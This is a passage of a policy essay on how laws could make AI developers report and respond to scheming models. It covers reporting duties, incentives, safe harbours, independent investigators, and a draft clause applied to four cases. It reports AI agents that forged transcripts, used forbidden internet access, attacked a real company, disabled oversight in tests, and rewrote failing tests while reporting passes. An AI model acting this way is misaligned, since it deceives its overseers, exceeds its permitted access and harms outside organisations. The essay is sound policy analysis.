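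Much of the work would be sorting incidents, which can be done in advance with a good definition. A developer could send a separate notice for each event on a short list of serious ones and a quarterly count of the rest, such as cases where coding agents misreport their tests. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest letting companies combine and anonymise reports. The counts would still be useful, because a sudden rise after a new model's release would be worth asking about.

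The agency also needs to be able to move events from one list to the other. Some kinds of incident will stop being informative once everybody understands them, and new kinds will appear. New York's regulator has general power to make rules, but California's does not. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer every year, but the required review does not cover the definition of critical safety incident.

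Duplicate reports are another avoidable burden. In the United States, 22 federal agencies run at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of which overlap. California and New York can both accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of their own, which would help if Congress passed one. Until then, the three states could agree on a common form.

### What ends the duty

Drafters usually write much more about how a duty starts than about how it ends. A reporting duty is fairly easy to end. The EU code ends it with a final report and requires the developer to keep the documents for at least five years. A restriction on a model is harder to end, and if no end condition is stated, the company will decide when to lift it.

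A fixed pause is simple, but waiting doesn't make a model safer. Retraining followed by a clean result on the same test isn't enough either, because the model may have learned to recognise the test. Redwood Research would not let a company restart a scheming model just because the company believed it had found and fixed the cause. An independent group would have to agree that using the model was the best way for the company to reduce risk.

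The post also describes how a permit system could handle this. In the original safety case, the developer would promise to stop using the model if strong evidence of scheming appeared. To resume use, the developer would have to submit a new case showing that the precautions would hold even if the model were scheming. This is a good test for ending a restriction, because nobody has to prove that the model has become honest. The only other ground for ending it should be proof that the original finding was a mistake.

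### Paying companies not to look

A trigger that punishes discovery rewards a company for not looking. Suppose finding a deceptive model would cost its developer an amount $F$ in lost business. If the developer doesn't look, outsiders find the problem anyway with probability $r$, and the developer then pays $F$ plus a penalty $G$. On money alone, looking pays only if $F < r(F+G)$, which means

$$G > F\,\frac{1-r}{r}$$

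If discovery would cost $50 million and outsiders have a 10 per cent chance of finding the problem, the penalty has to exceed $450 million. California's maximum is $1 million, and it applies to incidents that a company has discovered and failed to report. This formula leaves out other good reasons for a company to look, above all avoiding the damage a dangerous model might do to the company itself. But it suggests that a modest fine won't do much, and that raising the chance of outside discovery would help a great deal, since at 50 per cent the penalty only has to exceed $50 million.

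Wei and Heim also cite research finding that firms may deliberately keep fewer incident records if they expect those records to turn up in a lawsuit. AI developers might delete transcripts sooner, or ask lawyers to run every investigation so that the findings stay privileged.

A usable trigger should include **a duty to detect** scheming. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents, but sets no minimum standard for identifying them. Legislators could set a minimum period for keeping logs and require companies to follow up on security alerts. They should be careful about prescribing a particular monitoring method, because methods date quickly and training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide the behavior being monitored. It would be better to measure results. For example, an auditor could plant known examples of tampering among ordinary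 transcripts and count how many the company's monitors catch.

Safe harbours reduce the penalty for discovering evidence of scheming. The usual model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone.

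American railways tried to copy this system, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much more willing to join, because they compete fiercely and share little about their models. Removing names would hardly help, because there are so few developers that anyone in the industry could guess which one had 1,200 agents on a message board.

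Evidence also supports a tougher approach. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10 per cent, perhaps because companies became more careful. Wei and Heim think a single system rarely serves both learning and punishment well, because the two goals call for opposite designs. An AI law could separate them by barring the state from using a prompt notice as evidence for a fine, while still letting it fine a company for poor monitoring or for hiding an incident if it found evidence elsewhere. Individual employees could have a confidential channel closer to the aviation one. They also need stronger protection, since LawAI puts the penalty for violating California's whistleblower protections at $10,000, a trivial sum for these companies.

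**Outside investigators** make it more likely that someone else finds the truth. The National Transportation Safety Board, which has no power to regulate, investigates accidents and lets outside experts and the parties involved take part. Wei and Heim think this makes companies more willing to cooperate, partly because they get access to what the investigation learns. They also warn that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that would make its own work look bad, which is another reason to keep the investigator separate.

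Wijk and colleagues did some of this work after July, but OpenAI decided what they could examine. An investigator with legal powers could also have asked about matters that were off limits to them. Arnold and Llerena list several, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long detection took and whether earlier incidents should have warned the company. Full investigations are expensive, so they should be rare, perhaps a few a year across the industry.

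### Would anyone act on it?

Even a well-drafted trigger may fail because nobody wants to do what it requires. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in 2024 that catching a model trying to escape might not stop its developer from deploying it. Redwood's later post repeats the point and adds that continuing could be justified. A responsible company might believe that a scheming model, closely watched, would help it reduce the dangers from other companies' models, but an irresponsible company could use the same argument.

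The post gives a rough personal estimate that continuing under much the same precautions, while learning from every attempt caught, would bring only one to five times more risk than the developer had already run. But it says deploying a known schemer is for "truly desperate circumstances", and its minimum policy is much stricter. The first time a company found that a model in ordinary use had seriously tried to escape or sabotage research, it would announce this publicly and halt virtually all use of every model at least about as capable. The independent group would then decide about restarting, and the company would publish the group's membership and its own reasons. The post predicts that real companies would do less.

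Some advocates of a pause think the moment for action has already passed. They want retroactive if-then commitments, under which companies would do whatever they would have promised a few years ago. In 2020, a company might well have promised to pause if a model showed what looked like deception or pretended to share its developer's aims. Models have since done both, at least in tests, and companies have not paused. These advocates think companies should pause when a model looks potentially dangerous, so it doesn't matter much to them whether the tests were conclusive.

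This proposal is useful as a check on moving goalposts. If people would once have called a result alarming, a company should be able to explain what it has learned since that makes the result less alarming. But the proposal makes a poor rule, because it is too easy to invent the promise after seeing the evidence. Someone in 2020 might have written a vague condition that a model playing a part in a contrived scenario would meet, and later regretted writing it. The proposed condition for resuming development is also unworkable, because it requires AI safety researchers to agree on what precautions are needed, and they may never agree.

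Recent events are a better argument against pessimism, since they seem to show that evidence can change what governments and companies do. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science" (quoted by Casper and colleagues), but he revived parts of the bill after the summer's incidents, according to Kuang. OpenAI also paused some of its training, though it had no clear written duty to do so.

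But this evidence arrived after agents had broken into other organisations, and the companies chose the length and scope of their own pauses. If a model deceives only its developer, nobody outside the company has a reason to complain. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded, and that this record led engineers to neglect warnings. A company that has caught its model lying several times, with no harm resulting, could easily become complacent in the same way. Ziosi and colleagues are right that acting too early can also entrench bad policies, so a trigger should specify in advance who will decide and by when, but leave that person some freedom in choosing the remedy.

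### A draft clause and four cases

The choices above could lead to a clause like this:

> 1. A developer must notify the agency within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect that one of its AI models, released or not, has done or attempted either of the following:
>    (a) falsifying, hiding or disabling a log, monitor or test that people or software use to oversee an AI model;
>    (b) entering a computer system without its owner's permission, or leaving an environment meant to contain the model.
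> 2. The model's intentions are irrelevant. Paragraph 1(a) does not cover an event if the developer can show that an ordinary fault caused it.
> 3. Paragraph 1 does not cover behaviour that a test was meant to elicit, if the developer recorded that purpose beforehand and the effects stayed inside the test.
> 4. After giving notice, the developer must keep all relevant records and suspend the use that led to the event.
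> 5. If an independent investigator confirms the event and finds that a repeat could cause serious harm, the developer must withhold the access that would make such harm possible. This duty ends when the investigator accepts that the finding was mistaken, or that the precautions would hold even if the model tried again.
> 6. The agency may not use a prompt notice as evidence for a penalty, but may penalise a failure to maintain reasonable monitoring.
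> 7. The agency may let developers report minor events together each quarter.

Applied to the July incident, paragraph 1(b) would have required OpenAI to give notice by about 29 May, three days after it discovered its agents' forbidden internet access, and to suspend the training runs involved until it had contained the problem. Nobody would have needed to decide whether the agents meant to deceive anyone. The forged transcripts would have come under paragraph 1(a) once someone found them, and OpenAI could have added them to the same file.

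An investigator would then have had to decide how far to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using. OpenAI's experiments suggested that the dangerous behaviour was much rarer when the model ran with the instructions and software in its coding product. If the investigator agreed, they could have let customers keep the product and barred OpenAI from running the model in hacking tests without those protections.

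**A reckless but open intrusion.** When Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it assumed was part of an exercise, it hid nothing, so California's clause did not apply, but paragraph 1(b) of the draft clearly would. The exemption for tests wouldn't apply, because the attack had effects outside the exercise. Anthropic did not find the January incident until August, so the 72 hours would have started then. The agency could have asked whether a company with reasonable monitoring would have found it sooner, although it would be hard to fault a company for being slow when finding the incident meant searching hundreds of millions of transcripts. The restriction would mostly concern internet access during exercises, and it could end once somebody had checked that the environment was closed.

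Researchers might stage a scheming test by rerunning Apollo's scenario, in which a model has a chance to disable an oversight mechanism. If they record this purpose in a label beforehand and the effects stay inside the test, no notice is due, even if the model disables the mechanism every time. The result would go into the developer's next risk assessment. The label covers only the behaviour it names, so a company could not exempt everything by labelling all its tests this way. The developer would still be responsible for forged logs in a test labelled as measuring hacking skill, and an auditor could compare the labels with the instructions the model received.

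A developer would not have to report an ordinary chatbot falsehood, such as telling a customer that an airline gives refunds when it doesn't. The customer may have a complaint against the airline, but the chatbot has not interfered with anything people use to oversee it. A coding agent that rewrites a failing test and tells its user that the program passed has falsified a check on its own work, which falls under paragraph 1(a). This probably happens far too often for individual notices, so the agency would have to use paragraph 7 from the first day and decide which cases are minor. A faked test on a hobbyist's website could go into the quarterly count, but a faked test on software that monitors other agents should be reported to the agency within 72 hours.
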